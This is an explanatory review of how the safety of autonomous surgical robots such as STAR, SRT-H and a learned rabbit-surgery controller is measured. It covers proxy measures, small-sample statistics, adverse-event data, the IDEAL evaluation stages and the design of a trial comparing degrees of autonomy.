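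To prevent the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than set responses to particular faults. Training matters most with the most reliable machines, because their operators get the least practice. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* raises the same concern about surgeons whose robots rarely fail.

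In the da Vinci driving experiment, participants understood the situation slightly better with each scenario, but did not take over any faster. All four scenarios happened at the same place, so participants may just have become familiar with it. A better test of training for surgeons would be whether they still perform well when the robot stops helping. Simulator practice takes time outside the operation, but doesn't add to the workload during it. Sewing some stitches by hand maintains the skill, but the surgeon has to do those stitches without the robot's help.

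Keeping the surgeon partly in control seems the most promising approach for soft-tissue surgery, although the evidence is still indirect. If taking over after a failure is a serious concern, Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. In the needle-driving experiment by Fontanelli's team, participants using shared control could correct errors as they went, whereas supervised control often failed. The extra workload may be small, since in the colonoscopy experiment steering with assistance was at most slightly more demanding than letting the software steer.

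A surgeon might also keep a hand on a control that moves with the robot. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) proposes that feeling the robot's commands could help a supervisor anticipate what it will do, even if the supervisor doesn't influence those commands. This hypothesis would be easy to test on systems whose hand controllers already move during autonomous motion.

None of these remedies helps if the surgeon can't do the task by hand. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues observe in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019) that surgeons can take over from the robot in most current forms of autonomy, but that some microsurgery is at or beyond the limits of human ability. Bainbridge's advice for failures that happen too fast for an operator to handle also applies here. The machine needs a reliable automatic response, and designers should not build the system if they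 can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

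## Patient safety: what is measured and what studies found

Few studies of autonomous surgical robots measure harm to patients, or even to animals. Most measure something that should correlate with harm, such as how far a needle landed from its target. These substitutes are reasonable in early experiments, because serious injuries are rare and excised tissue can't develop complications, but some are much more closely related to injury than others.

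### Measures of safety, from the instrument to the patient

| Measure | What it stands in for | Strength of the link to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | An instrument in the wrong place | Weak, because the harm depends on what lies next to the target |
| Force on tissue | Bruising, tearing, perforation | Moderate, if the tissue's breaking point is known |
| Breached motion limits | Damage at the incision or to anatomy that the robot should avoid | Moderate, if the limit is in the right place |
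| Interventions and aborts | Errors that the robot would have made alone | Weak to moderate, because a cautious operator intervenes more |
| Quality of the repair | Leaks, narrowing, poor healing | Fairly strong, but the result depends on the test |
| Complications | Nothing, since they are the harm itself | Direct |
| Long-term outcome | Nothing | Direct, but slow to appear and affected by much besides the robot |

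Position error is the easiest of these to record. A needle 1 mm off target may be harmless in the middle of a bowel wall but dangerous beside an artery. A learned controller with a smaller error can also behave more dangerously. Yee and colleagues, who carried out the rabbit appendix operations, first compared 31 designs of their controller in a simulator. Across one series of designs, the average error in reproducing the surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs in which the robot badly strained the port, the tube through which an instrument enters the body, rose from 6% to 69%. This is likely because the recordings contain only the surgeon's movements, so this error doesn't measure what the controller does after it makes a mistake.

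Force is more closely related to injury, and it can rise without the operator feeling any extra strain. This happened in the eye-model experiment, where one surgeon pressed much harder on the retina when using the robot.

Motion limits matter in keyhole surgery because the instrument's shaft should pivot at the port. If the pivot point drifts, the shaft drags on the abdominal wall. However, a robot can have few breaches simply because it does little. One general-purpose model for medical robots strained the port in only 12% of its simulated runs, but it never closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore chose their design by counting runs that completed the approach without a breach.

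The quality of a repair is the measure closest to patient harm itself. In bowel surgery, a wide gap between stitches can leak, which can be fatal. Peter Kim, a surgeon on the STAR team, said in Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* that a significant leak raises the risk of death by three to ten times.

Researchers test for leaks by raising the pressure inside the bowel, but the results vary so much with the set-up that a leak pressure means little without a comparison from the same experiment. In a bench test, *Stapled versus handsewn closure of enterotomy for intracorporeal overlap anastomosis* found average leak pressures of 30.1 mmHg for stapled bowel and 21.6 mmHg for hand-sewn bowel. Fahmy, Trabia and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Vivo and Simulation Comparison of Leakage*, measured about 283 mmHg for two ways of joining pig bowel.

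### STAR's first bowel repairs

STAR's 2016 experiments are probably the best-known evidence that an autonomous robot can outperform surgeons. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) reported that STAR achieved better outcomes than expert surgeons and teleoperated robots, both in excised pig tissue and in living pigs. According to HospiMedica's *Autonomous Surgical Robots Outperform Human Hands*, the researchers measured stitch spacing, leak pressure, the number of mistakes that required pulling the needle out, time taken and narrowing of the bowel.

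STAR did not perform better on every measure. The researchers found no significant difference in misplaced needles, according to Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016). STAR was also slower. In living animals, its fastest operation took 35 minutes, while the control operation by hand took 8, according to Medical Design Briefs (2016). The researchers noted that the same repair takes 30 to 90 minutes in ordinary keyhole surgery, but the 8-minute operation is the more direct comparison.

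The results also come from a robot and a person working together. Strickland reports in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that researchers helped in about 40% of trials. Saeidi and colleagues later reported a similar result, with 57.8% of stitches completed without adjustment. Blake Hannaford, a robotics researcher outside the team, told Strickland that people had placed the markers STAR relied on, and that surgeons often join bowel with staplers "which can do the whole thing in seconds". Beating hand-sewn stitches doesn't show that the robot is safer for a patient who would otherwise have had a stapled repair.

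### The 2022 version in phantoms and pigs

The keyhole version of STAR had a better comparison, at least on phantoms. Saeidi and colleagues had STAR sew five artificial bowels, while four surgeons each sewed one with hand-held instruments and one with a teleoperated da Vinci. All the bowels moved as if the patient were breathing.

| Measure | STAR | Teleoperated da Vinci | Hand-held instruments |
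|---|---|---|---|
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average spacing (mm) | 3.05 | 1.58 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation of spacing (mm) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Coefficient of variation of spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Coefficient of variation of bite depth | 30% | 33% | 54% |
| Time (minutes) | 55 | 32 | 51 |

STAR needed significantly fewer corrections than either alternative. This reduces tissue damage, since every failed attempt can leave an extra hole. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a correction was counted for STAR when the operator made an adjustment, but for the surgeons when the needle went in and came straight out again.

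The result for spacing depends on how one measures consistency. Saeidi and colleagues used the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / average × 100%

By this measure, STAR was the most consistent, but in millimetres the spacing varied least with the da Vinci. The surgeons were told to sew as they would in a patient, and they chose to place their stitches closer together than STAR's target of 3 mm. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about one in 40 would exceed 4.7 mm with STAR and 2.9 mm with the da Vinci. Leaks are more likely at the widest gaps, so the more consistent repair was not necessarily the safer one. Closer stitches aren't always better either, because they can restrict the blood supply. Liquid flowed most smoothly through the repairs made with STAR, but the team did not measure the pressure at which the repairs leaked.

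The team measured leak pressure in living pigs. STAR operated on four, and a surgeon operated on a fifth with hand-held instruments as a control. The team did not compare STAR with teleoperation because the hospital restricted its da Vinci to human patients. After a week, the researchers removed the repaired bowel and tested it. They stopped each test at 1.2 pounds per square inch (about 62 mmHg) to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope.

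| Animal | Stitches | Stitches corrected | Leak pressure (mmHg) | Change in weight (kg) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 12 | +3.7 | 60 |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 6 | +1.9 | 56 |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | At least 62 | −1.8 | 66 |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | At least 62 | −1.7 | 67 |
| By hand, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | At least 62 | +2.0 | 26 |

The operator corrected 29 of STAR's 86 stitches (34%), and the surgeon repositioned the needle for 9 of 21 (43%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wound healing and inflammation looked similar in all five animals. In the leak tests, two of STAR's four repairs gave way at low pressures, while the surgeon's held to the limit. STAR's reported average, equivalent to about 36 mmHg, does not show this split. The tests therefore only partly support Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that STAR could match expert surgeons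 in making a leak-free repair.

The measures were also inconsistent. The repair with the fewest corrections leaked at 12 mmHg, while the one with the most held up to the pressure limit. The pigs with the two weaker repairs gained weight, which is usually a sign of recovery, while the pigs with the two stronger repairs lost weight. With so few animals, these patterns may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to judge a repair by the number of corrections.

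STAR placed 83% of stitches correctly at the first attempt on phantoms made of artificial bowel, but only 66% in pigs. The frequently quoted figure of 83% autonomous suturing comes from the phantom tests. Swollen tissue, leaking gas, awkwardly placed ports and bending tools all contributed to the difference. STAR's software for detecting pauses in breathing was almost as accurate in pigs (90.0%) as on phantoms (91.5%), so testing that component alone would not have revealed the drop in suturing accuracy.

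The team also gave STAR less autonomy in the animals. An operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle, and the robot had stricter speed limits. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the animal results come from a more closely supervised robot than the phantom results.

### Clipping and cutting with SRT-H

STAR followed rules that engineers had written for one kind of repair, whereas SRT-H learned from demonstrations. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on eight excised pig gallbladders not used in its training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

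Krieger, who also worked on this robot, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that it performed only the middle part of gallbladder removal. It placed three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each between the clips.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes SRT-H's two-layer controller. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes recent endoscope images and produces an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also decides whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, substitutes an instruction such as "move right arm to the right". The lower layer turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. To teach the robot to recover, the researchers deliberately started some demonstrations with the instruments in the wrong place.

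Recovery matters because the procedure has 17 steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin it. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, then

chance of completing all 17 steps = s^17

At 99% per step, the robot would complete only 84% of procedures. To complete 95%, it would need about 99.7% per step.

SRT-H corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. These corrections could be read as successful recoveries or as near misses. A video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the upper layer redirects it to one. The upper layer chose the right correction only 70% of the time in testing, but it can choose again three seconds later. A later correction can fix a missed grasp but not a cut through the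 wrong tube, so the average would be more informative if it separated reversible mistakes from irreversible ones.

People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, which let them work on the same tissue but left no finished result to compare. The evidence for safety is therefore that the robot completed every step without needing rescue. Krieger said the next stage was operations on living pigs.

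### Appendix removal in live rabbits

In the September 2026 study by Yee and colleagues, a learned controller cut living tissue with an electric current, and the team then observed the animals for a week. As far as the researchers know, no learned controller had done this in a living animal before.

The controller, trained on the 849 recordings described earlier, operated on all four rabbits on a single day. For each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared the arms' starting positions with those in the recordings, and handed over control. The surgeon then selected each phase by pressing a key.

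The five conditions for the cutting current, or safety gates, were as follows:

- The network's request for current exceeded a set threshold.
- The network made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was armed.
- The operator's interlock permitted it.

The second gate filters out momentary errors, and the third keeps an open instrument from burning tissue it has not grasped. The operator's interlock does not depend on the network. Before the operations, the team tested the network on recordings that were not in its training data. They set maximum rates of 0.05 for firing the current wrongly and 0.30 for failing to fire it, because a missed cut is easier to correct than an unwanted burn. The network's rates were 0.019 and 0.032.

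| Result | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the network's control (seconds) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 14.7 | None |
| Time with the current on (seconds) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | None |
| Largest drift at the port (mm) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.84 | Not applicable |
| Starting measurements within the range of the recordings | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not applicable |
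| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the three completed operations, the robot went from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. The cutting jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while the current was on. Drift at the port stayed far below the 5 mm at which the system would have aborted, and all readings above 5 mm that day came while a person was teleoperating the robot. This doesn't show that the network was safer than a person, because the two probably did different work, with people moving the arms into place and the network making short movements it had been trained to make.

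In the fourth rabbit, the left arm's joints were in an awkward configuration when the surgeon handed over control. A separate controller that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the network could move it, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to this controller rather than the network. This is a fair judgement of the network, but a patient would depend on the whole system, which failed at the handover in one of four cases. The stop also worked as a safety measure, because it happened before the network had acted on the tissue.

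The surgeon's key presses were essential because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of steps, about as often as a random choice among the four phases would. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had failed in a more worrying way, typically jumping to the last phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In the simulator, the team compared the software with a sequence of correct phases that stood in for the surgeon. When the software chose the phase, the share of runs that completed the approach without a breach fell from 81% to 25%, and the share that strained the port rose from 19% to 50%. Giving this system one more decision therefore made it less reliable and possibly more dangerous.

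The chosen design strained the port in 19% of simulated runs, but never in about 18 minutes of tests on a dead rabbit or in the operations on live rabbits. However, the study had no control group in which a surgeon did the whole operation. The week of follow-up also can't show which method is better, because the rabbit whose operation the surgeon finished by hand did as well as the other three.

### Other recent experiments

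Other work in living animals has focused on assistance. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Long and colleagues, in which a robot trained in simulation held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal, without using an electric current. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in vivo. The view was better and the surgeon's workload lower than with a human assistant. A better view could plausibly prevent injuries, but it belongs near the top of the table of measures, far from complications.

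*EndoRSI* (October 2026), a study of robots that steer an endoscope, again used excised tissue. Its design is a useful model for comparing degrees of autonomy. In one group of three pig windpipes, the researchers alternated between autonomous controllers and teleoperation by an experienced and a novice operator, with seven attempts per method in each windpipe. They counted emergency stops separately from ordinary failures, which distinguishes a robot that gets stuck from one that someone has to stop. However, the study had only one operator at each level of experience, so the comparison partly depends on those two individuals.

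### Adverse-event reports from hospitals

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report malfunctions, injuries and deaths to an FDA database called MAUDE. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 da Vinci reports from January 2015 to June 2025, compared with an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations.

| Reported event | Rate per 100,000 operations |
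|---|---|
| Any report | 420.1 |
| Injury | 55.2 |
| Switch to another surgical method | 21.8 |
| Death | 3.1 |
| Abandoned operation | 2.1 |

Injuries and deaths together come to about 58 per 100,000. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises an earlier analysis of 2000 to 2013, which found a mean of 83.4 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. The decline may reflect better instruments, more experienced surgeons or less complete reporting. More autonomy can't explain it, because the da Vinci remained teleoperated throughout.

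That is also the main reason these reports can't compare degrees of autonomy. Many of the faults also have little to do with whether the surgeon or the robot is in control. In the earlier analysis, the most common specific fault was a piece of a burnt or broken instrument falling into the patient (14.7% of reports), followed by electrical arcing (10.5%). Unintended activation of an instrument (8.6%) and software errors (5.0%) are more relevant to autonomy, since an autonomous robot would depend even more on its software.

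Reported injury and death rates can differ greatly between robots with the same degree of autonomy. Surgeons teleoperate both the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, and the more common X and Xi models. Hsieh and Huang found that the rate of reported injuries was 29.9 times as high with the SP as with the X and Xi, and the rate of reported deaths was 6.2 times as high. The SP may be riskier, but hospitals may also use it for different patients and operations, or report its problems more often. The type of surgery matters too, as the earlier analysis found 2.2 times as many adverse events per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. The same explanations would be possible if an autonomous robot had a higher or lower rate than the da Vinci.

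*Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a different device, describes more general weaknesses of MAUDE. Many events go unreported, publicity can prompt extra reports, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't count how often people use each device, so Hsieh and Huang had to estimate the number of operations separately.

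Joint replacement may eventually offer a better comparison, because its robots divide control between surgeon and machine in different ways. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* covers robots including the MAKO, whose arm resists movement beyond a planned boundary, and the NAVIO/Cori, a hand-held tool with software limits. It argues that these design differences probably affect how each robot fails. But the robots also differ in how they image the bone and register its position, so a difference in injuries would not necessarily come from how they divide control.

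Regulators are still working out how to assess autonomous robots. In September, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reported the draft and plans for a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated systems. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to the workshop, on 2 and 3 December, to discuss how to weigh the benefits and risks. Future reports would be useful for comparing degrees of autonomy only if each recorded the robot's mode, what the operator was doing and whether a handover had just taken place.

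### Whether more autonomy has reduced injuries

No study described here found fewer injuries with a higher degree of autonomy, in patients or in living animals. The closest evidence in favour is that STAR required fewer needle corrections on phantoms, since each correction can damage tissue. In the rabbit study's simulator, where only the source of the phase changed, the more autonomous version did worse. Neither result is conclusive, because STAR's advantage was weaker in living tissue and a better phase detector could reverse the simulator result.

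A direct test that counted only serious injuries would be difficult. Suppose an autonomous robot halved the reported injury rate from 55.2 to 27.6 per 100,000 operations. A trial would need about 85,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The true injury rate is probably higher than the reported one, so the trial could be smaller, but it would still have to be very large.

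A more common complication would be a better target for a trial. If 5% of bowel repairs leaked under teleoperation and autonomy halved that to 2.5%, a trial comparing the two on the same robot would need only about 900 patients in each group. It would also show whether evenly spaced stitches and high leak pressures lead to fewer leaks in patients.

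## What laboratory and animal studies cannot show

Laboratory and animal studies are far smaller than such a trial. SRT-H's perfect record, for example, covers only eight pig gallbladders. *Prospective single-arm study of gastric surgery in experimental animals* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports eight successes in eight attempts. In that study, surgeons used the Kangduo SR2000, a Chinese teleoperated robot, to remove part of the stomach in living pigs.

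### How much a perfect record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of operations, and each operation is independent of the others. The chance of n operations without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A failure rate becomes hard to believe once this chance drops below 5%, so the highest plausible rate is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot succeeds in all eight operations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/8)). A robot that fails in one of every five operations would have a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight.

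| Operations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To support a failure rate below 1%, a team would need 299 operations without a failure, or 473 if one of them failed. To show that injuries are no more common than the da Vinci's reported 55.2 per 100,000 operations, it would need about 5,400 operations without an injury.

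*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three" for samples above 30, which puts the upper limit on the event rate at about 3/n when no events are observed. It also includes the caution that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. The count also depends on how failure is defined. Yu and colleagues counted an operation as a success if the surgeon finished it with the robot as planned, so an operation that injured the pig could still have counted as a success. They checked for complications separately and found none.

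### Repeated attempts on the same organ

The formula assumes independent operations, but repeated attempts on one organ tend to resemble each other, as stitches in one patient do.

In *EndoRSI*, an AI coding agent repeatedly revised the controller of a robot that steers an endoscope. The team then compared the final version, Gen4, with other methods on six pig windpipes. They made 231 attempts, seven for each method on each windpipe where that method was tested. Gen4 succeeded in all 21 of its attempts on the first three windpipes.

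To allow for the repetition, statisticians estimate how many independent attempts the data are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per specimen, and r is the correlation between attempts on the same specimen. Attempts on the same windpipe are no more alike than attempts on different ones when r = 0, and all have the same result when r = 1.

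| Correlation (r) | Effective number of attempts | Highest plausible failure rate after 21 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 43% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

On three new windpipes, Gen4 failed in 5 of 21 attempts (24%). That rate is above the limit for independent attempts but well within the limit for r = 0.5. Chance could explain some of the difference, and the team also changed the order of testing. The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Gen4's results on all six windpipes give a rough estimate of about 0.05, which would make 21 attempts equivalent to about 16 independent ones, but six windpipes are too few to estimate r reliably.

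If r is high, extra attempts on the same organs add very little information. With r at 0.5, 70 attempts on each of three windpipes give about as much information as 6 independent attempts, while the same 210 attempts spread over 30 windpipes give about as much as 53. Similar problems arise if one surgeon does every operation or if, as in the rabbit study, the team operates on every animal on the same day.

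### Phantoms, excised organs and healthy animals

A phantom usually doesn't bleed, and silicone doesn't swell or tear like living tissue. Researchers also remove some variation on purpose. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that grasps the loose thread between stitches, normally an assistant's job. The thread trailed from a silicone skin pad, and a tester held it taut and still so that differences between surgeons would not affect the results. Four controllers made 20 attempts each, with success rates from 50% to 75%. This is a reasonable way to compare controllers, but in an operation the thread may be slack, moving or covered in blood.

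A phantom can also be harder to navigate than the real organ. Gen4 passed through a flat opening in silicone in 17 of 21 attempts, fewer than in the first three windpipes. *EndoRSI* suggests that the gradually narrowing windpipes may have guided the endoscope's tip towards the centre.

Excised organs have real texture, but they do not move with breathing, carry flowing blood or develop later complications. If a robot nicks an artery in one, no blood covers the camera, and SRT-H's clips never had to hold against blood pressure. Performance can drop in a body that breathes and bleeds, as it did when STAR moved from phantoms to living pigs.

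Animals used in surgical research are often young and healthy. All eight pigs in the stomach study were three months old and in excellent health, whereas a person who needs this operation may have a tumour or scar tissue that sticks the organs together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that pigs and people differ in the layout of their blood vessels and in the length of the mesentery, the membrane that holds the bowel in place. These differences probably matter more for an autonomous robot than for a teleoperated one, because a surgeon can adapt to unfamiliar anatomy, while a controller trained on healthy pigs may not recognise it.

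Yu and colleagues followed the pigs for 21 days, which may be too short to detect gradual narrowing. The last blood tests were on day seven, when the average white-cell count was still 26 billion per litre, compared with 15 billion before surgery.

### The people in the experiment

Many workload experiments tested students or other novices, who seem to benefit more from a robot's help than experienced surgeons do. In *EndoRSI*, however, a novice who had seen only a demonstration and an operator with more than 100 hours of experience each steered the endoscope by hand and succeeded in all 21 attempts. Both did better than Gen4 on the same three windpipes. The task was too easy to reveal a difference in success between the novice and the experienced operator, so it could not show whether autonomy helps novices more than experts.

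Experimental sessions are usually short. In the pig operation described in *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, a veterinarian practised for 18 minutes and then controlled the robot for 32.5 minutes. That is too short to show how attention holds up over a full day of supervising a robot. Laboratory experiments also rarely include a full operating team, so they usually lack the shift changes and interruptions that occur during real operations.

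Rare failures may never occur in a small study. If a dangerous failure happens once in 100 operations, there is a 92% chance that it will not occur in a study of eight, and researchers then cannot observe how a surgeon would respond. Planting errors solves this problem but makes errors unrealistically common. Surgeons in the mock-overlay experiment may have been more alert than they would be with a reliable robot, but they still accepted most of the wrong suggestions.

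Developers often test their own robots. They know the weak points and may unintentionally arrange the tissue to suit the machine. Several researchers in the veterinarian's experiment list an affiliation with the company Rosota. Independent scoring helps with part of this problem. In *EndoRSI*, reviewers judged success or failure from videos of 546 attempts on phantoms and tissue. They agreed with the live record every time, but could not tell from the videos whether the operator had pressed the emergency stop.

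A study without a comparison group can't show an improvement, even if the scoring is independent. Yu and colleagues write that their robot's open console "significantly reduces" physical demand and frustration, but their evidence is eight sets of low NASA-TLX ratings for that robot alone.

### A humanoid robot operates on two pigs

The teleoperated humanoid operations announced in July 2026 show what a feasibility study in living animals can establish. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes using the Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to hold instruments designed for human hands.

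One senior surgeon, working from a console, removed the gallbladders of two living pigs. The team had planned to switch to conventional surgery if the pig became unstable, the surgeon could not see or reach the tissue safely, or the robot's limitations made it unsafe to continue. It did not have to switch in either operation.

| Measure | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time the surgeon spent controlling the robot | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
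| Times the team repositioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |
| Complications | No major ones | Minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver |

These operations showed that the robot could do much of a gallbladder removal in a live animal. However, it sometimes overheated, had limited strength and reach, and needed frequent repositioning. Its parts could not go through a steriliser, so the team put gloves over its arms. Four people involved in the operations rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

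The study could not establish how safe the robot is. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The second operation was faster, but practice or easier anatomy could explain that. The robot also didn't do one of the most dangerous parts, closing off the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the cystic artery, which supplies it. No suitable clip applier was available, so the surgeons removed one robotic arm from the field and used conventional keyhole instruments.

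UC San Diego's announcement made the results sound stronger than the paper by Liang and colleagues does. It described one operation as the work of two humanoids side by side, and reported a surgeon's view that a humanoid is just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. According to the paper, the second humanoid helped only briefly, during the first operation, and a person did most of the assisting. In bench tests, the instrument strayed by about 1.3 mm from a straight line and 10.4 mm from a circle 80 mm across. The paper gives the accuracy of specialised robots as about 1 mm.

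### Why these studies are still worth doing

Small studies can detect serious faults, but they are poor at proving safety. If a robot fails half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. An early *EndoRSI* controller appeared to work on recorded data, but on a silicone phantom it lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds. The operator had to press the emergency stop in all 16 attempts, and the team abandoned that design before testing it on tissue.

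In the laboratory, researchers can provoke failures that would be unacceptable in a patient, such as a dropped needle or blood on the lens. They can also repeat a task on the same organ with different methods, which is impossible when removing a patient's gallbladder. This makes comparisons between methods more convincing than absolute success rates. For example, Gen4 was the best autonomous method on all six windpipes. If the methods had been equally good, the chance of this would have been at most 1 in 8,000, even counting each windpipe as a single result.

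There is also an ethical reason for early testing. The IDEAL Collaboration, which develops guidance on evaluating surgical innovations, recommends investigating all predictable risks before human studies begin. It estimates that only 10% of medical devices get from development to their first test in people. Some of the others presumably fail for commercial reasons, but early testing spares patients from many bad designs.

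### The IDEAL stages

The IDEAL Collaboration's framework is named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains that surgery needs a different approach from drug trials because results depend on the surgeon's skill, devices change during testing, and strong preferences among surgeons and patients can make random assignment difficult.

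*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and Khan, 2024) adapted the stages for robots. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the framework means for robots that include AI. The patient numbers for stages 1 and 2a below come from *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*.

| Stage | Purpose | Typical study |
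|---|---|---|
| 0, preclinical | Find predictable risks | Tests of the AI alone, then simulators, cadavers or animals |
| 1, idea | Show that the procedure can work in people | Fewer than ten highly selected patients |
| 2a, development | Refine the procedure | A few selected patients |
| 2b, exploration | Learn how results vary, and agree on patients and outcomes for a trial | Cohorts at several hospitals |
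| 3, assessment | Compare with an appropriate alternative | Randomised trial |
| 4, long-term study | Detect rare or late problems | Monitoring in routine use |

The experiments with STAR, SRT-H and the rabbits all belong to stage 0. Many teleoperated robots have not gone through every stage either. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had evidence only from stages 0 to 2b, and that only Intuitive's had been fully evaluated.

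AI makes the stages harder to apply. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that an algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use, so the amount of data is a poor guide to its stage. *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024) argues that increasing autonomy requires continuous evaluation, because a single assessment soon becomes outdated.

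### A trial comparing degrees of autonomy

If a bowel-sewing robot had passed stages 0 to 2b, a stage 3 trial could randomly assign patients to have their bowel joined by teleoperation, shared control or supervised autonomy. The robot, instruments, incisions and software version would be the same in all three groups. Patients, and the doctors who check them for leaks, would not need to know which method the surgeon had used.

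Each surgeon would practise all three methods until their results levelled off, and then use all three in the trial. If each surgeon used only one, differences in skill could look like differences between methods. The formula for repeated attempts would also apply. With 50 patients per surgeon and a correlation of only 0.02 between results from the same surgeon, 900 patients would provide about as much information as 455 independent ones.

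The main outcome would be a leak within 30 days. Other outcomes would include injuries, repeat operations, deaths and later narrowing of the bowel. If autonomy lowers the leak rate from 5% to 2.5%, as assumed earlier, the trial would need 2,700 patients in three groups of 900, and somewhat more to allow for several comparisons.

The team would also measure workload, including the bedside assistant's, using both a questionnaire and a physiological signal such as pupil size. For each handover, the team would record who or what started it, how much warning the surgeon had, how long the takeover took and whether harm followed.

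If the surgeon had to take over and finish by hand, the patient would still count in their assigned group. Otherwise the results for the robot would leave out its hardest cases. Guzman and colleagues favour adaptive trials for evolving algorithms, so the design could allow researchers to drop a method that was clearly worse. An important change to the controller should start a new phase of the trial, because results from the old version might no longer apply.

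The trial would need stopping rules for individual operations and for the trial as a whole. During an operation, the surgeon would switch to teleoperation if the robot left its permitted area, lost track of the tissue or missed the same stitch twice. If teleoperation was also unsafe, the surgeon would switch to conventional surgery.

An independent committee would pause the trial after any death or serious injury that the robot's own action might have caused. It could also pause a group if at least four of its first 20 patients had leaks. This would happen 1.6% of the time if the true leak rate were 5%, and 59% of the time if it were a dangerous 20%. Because this rule would often miss a dangerous rate, the committee would have to check again as more patients joined.
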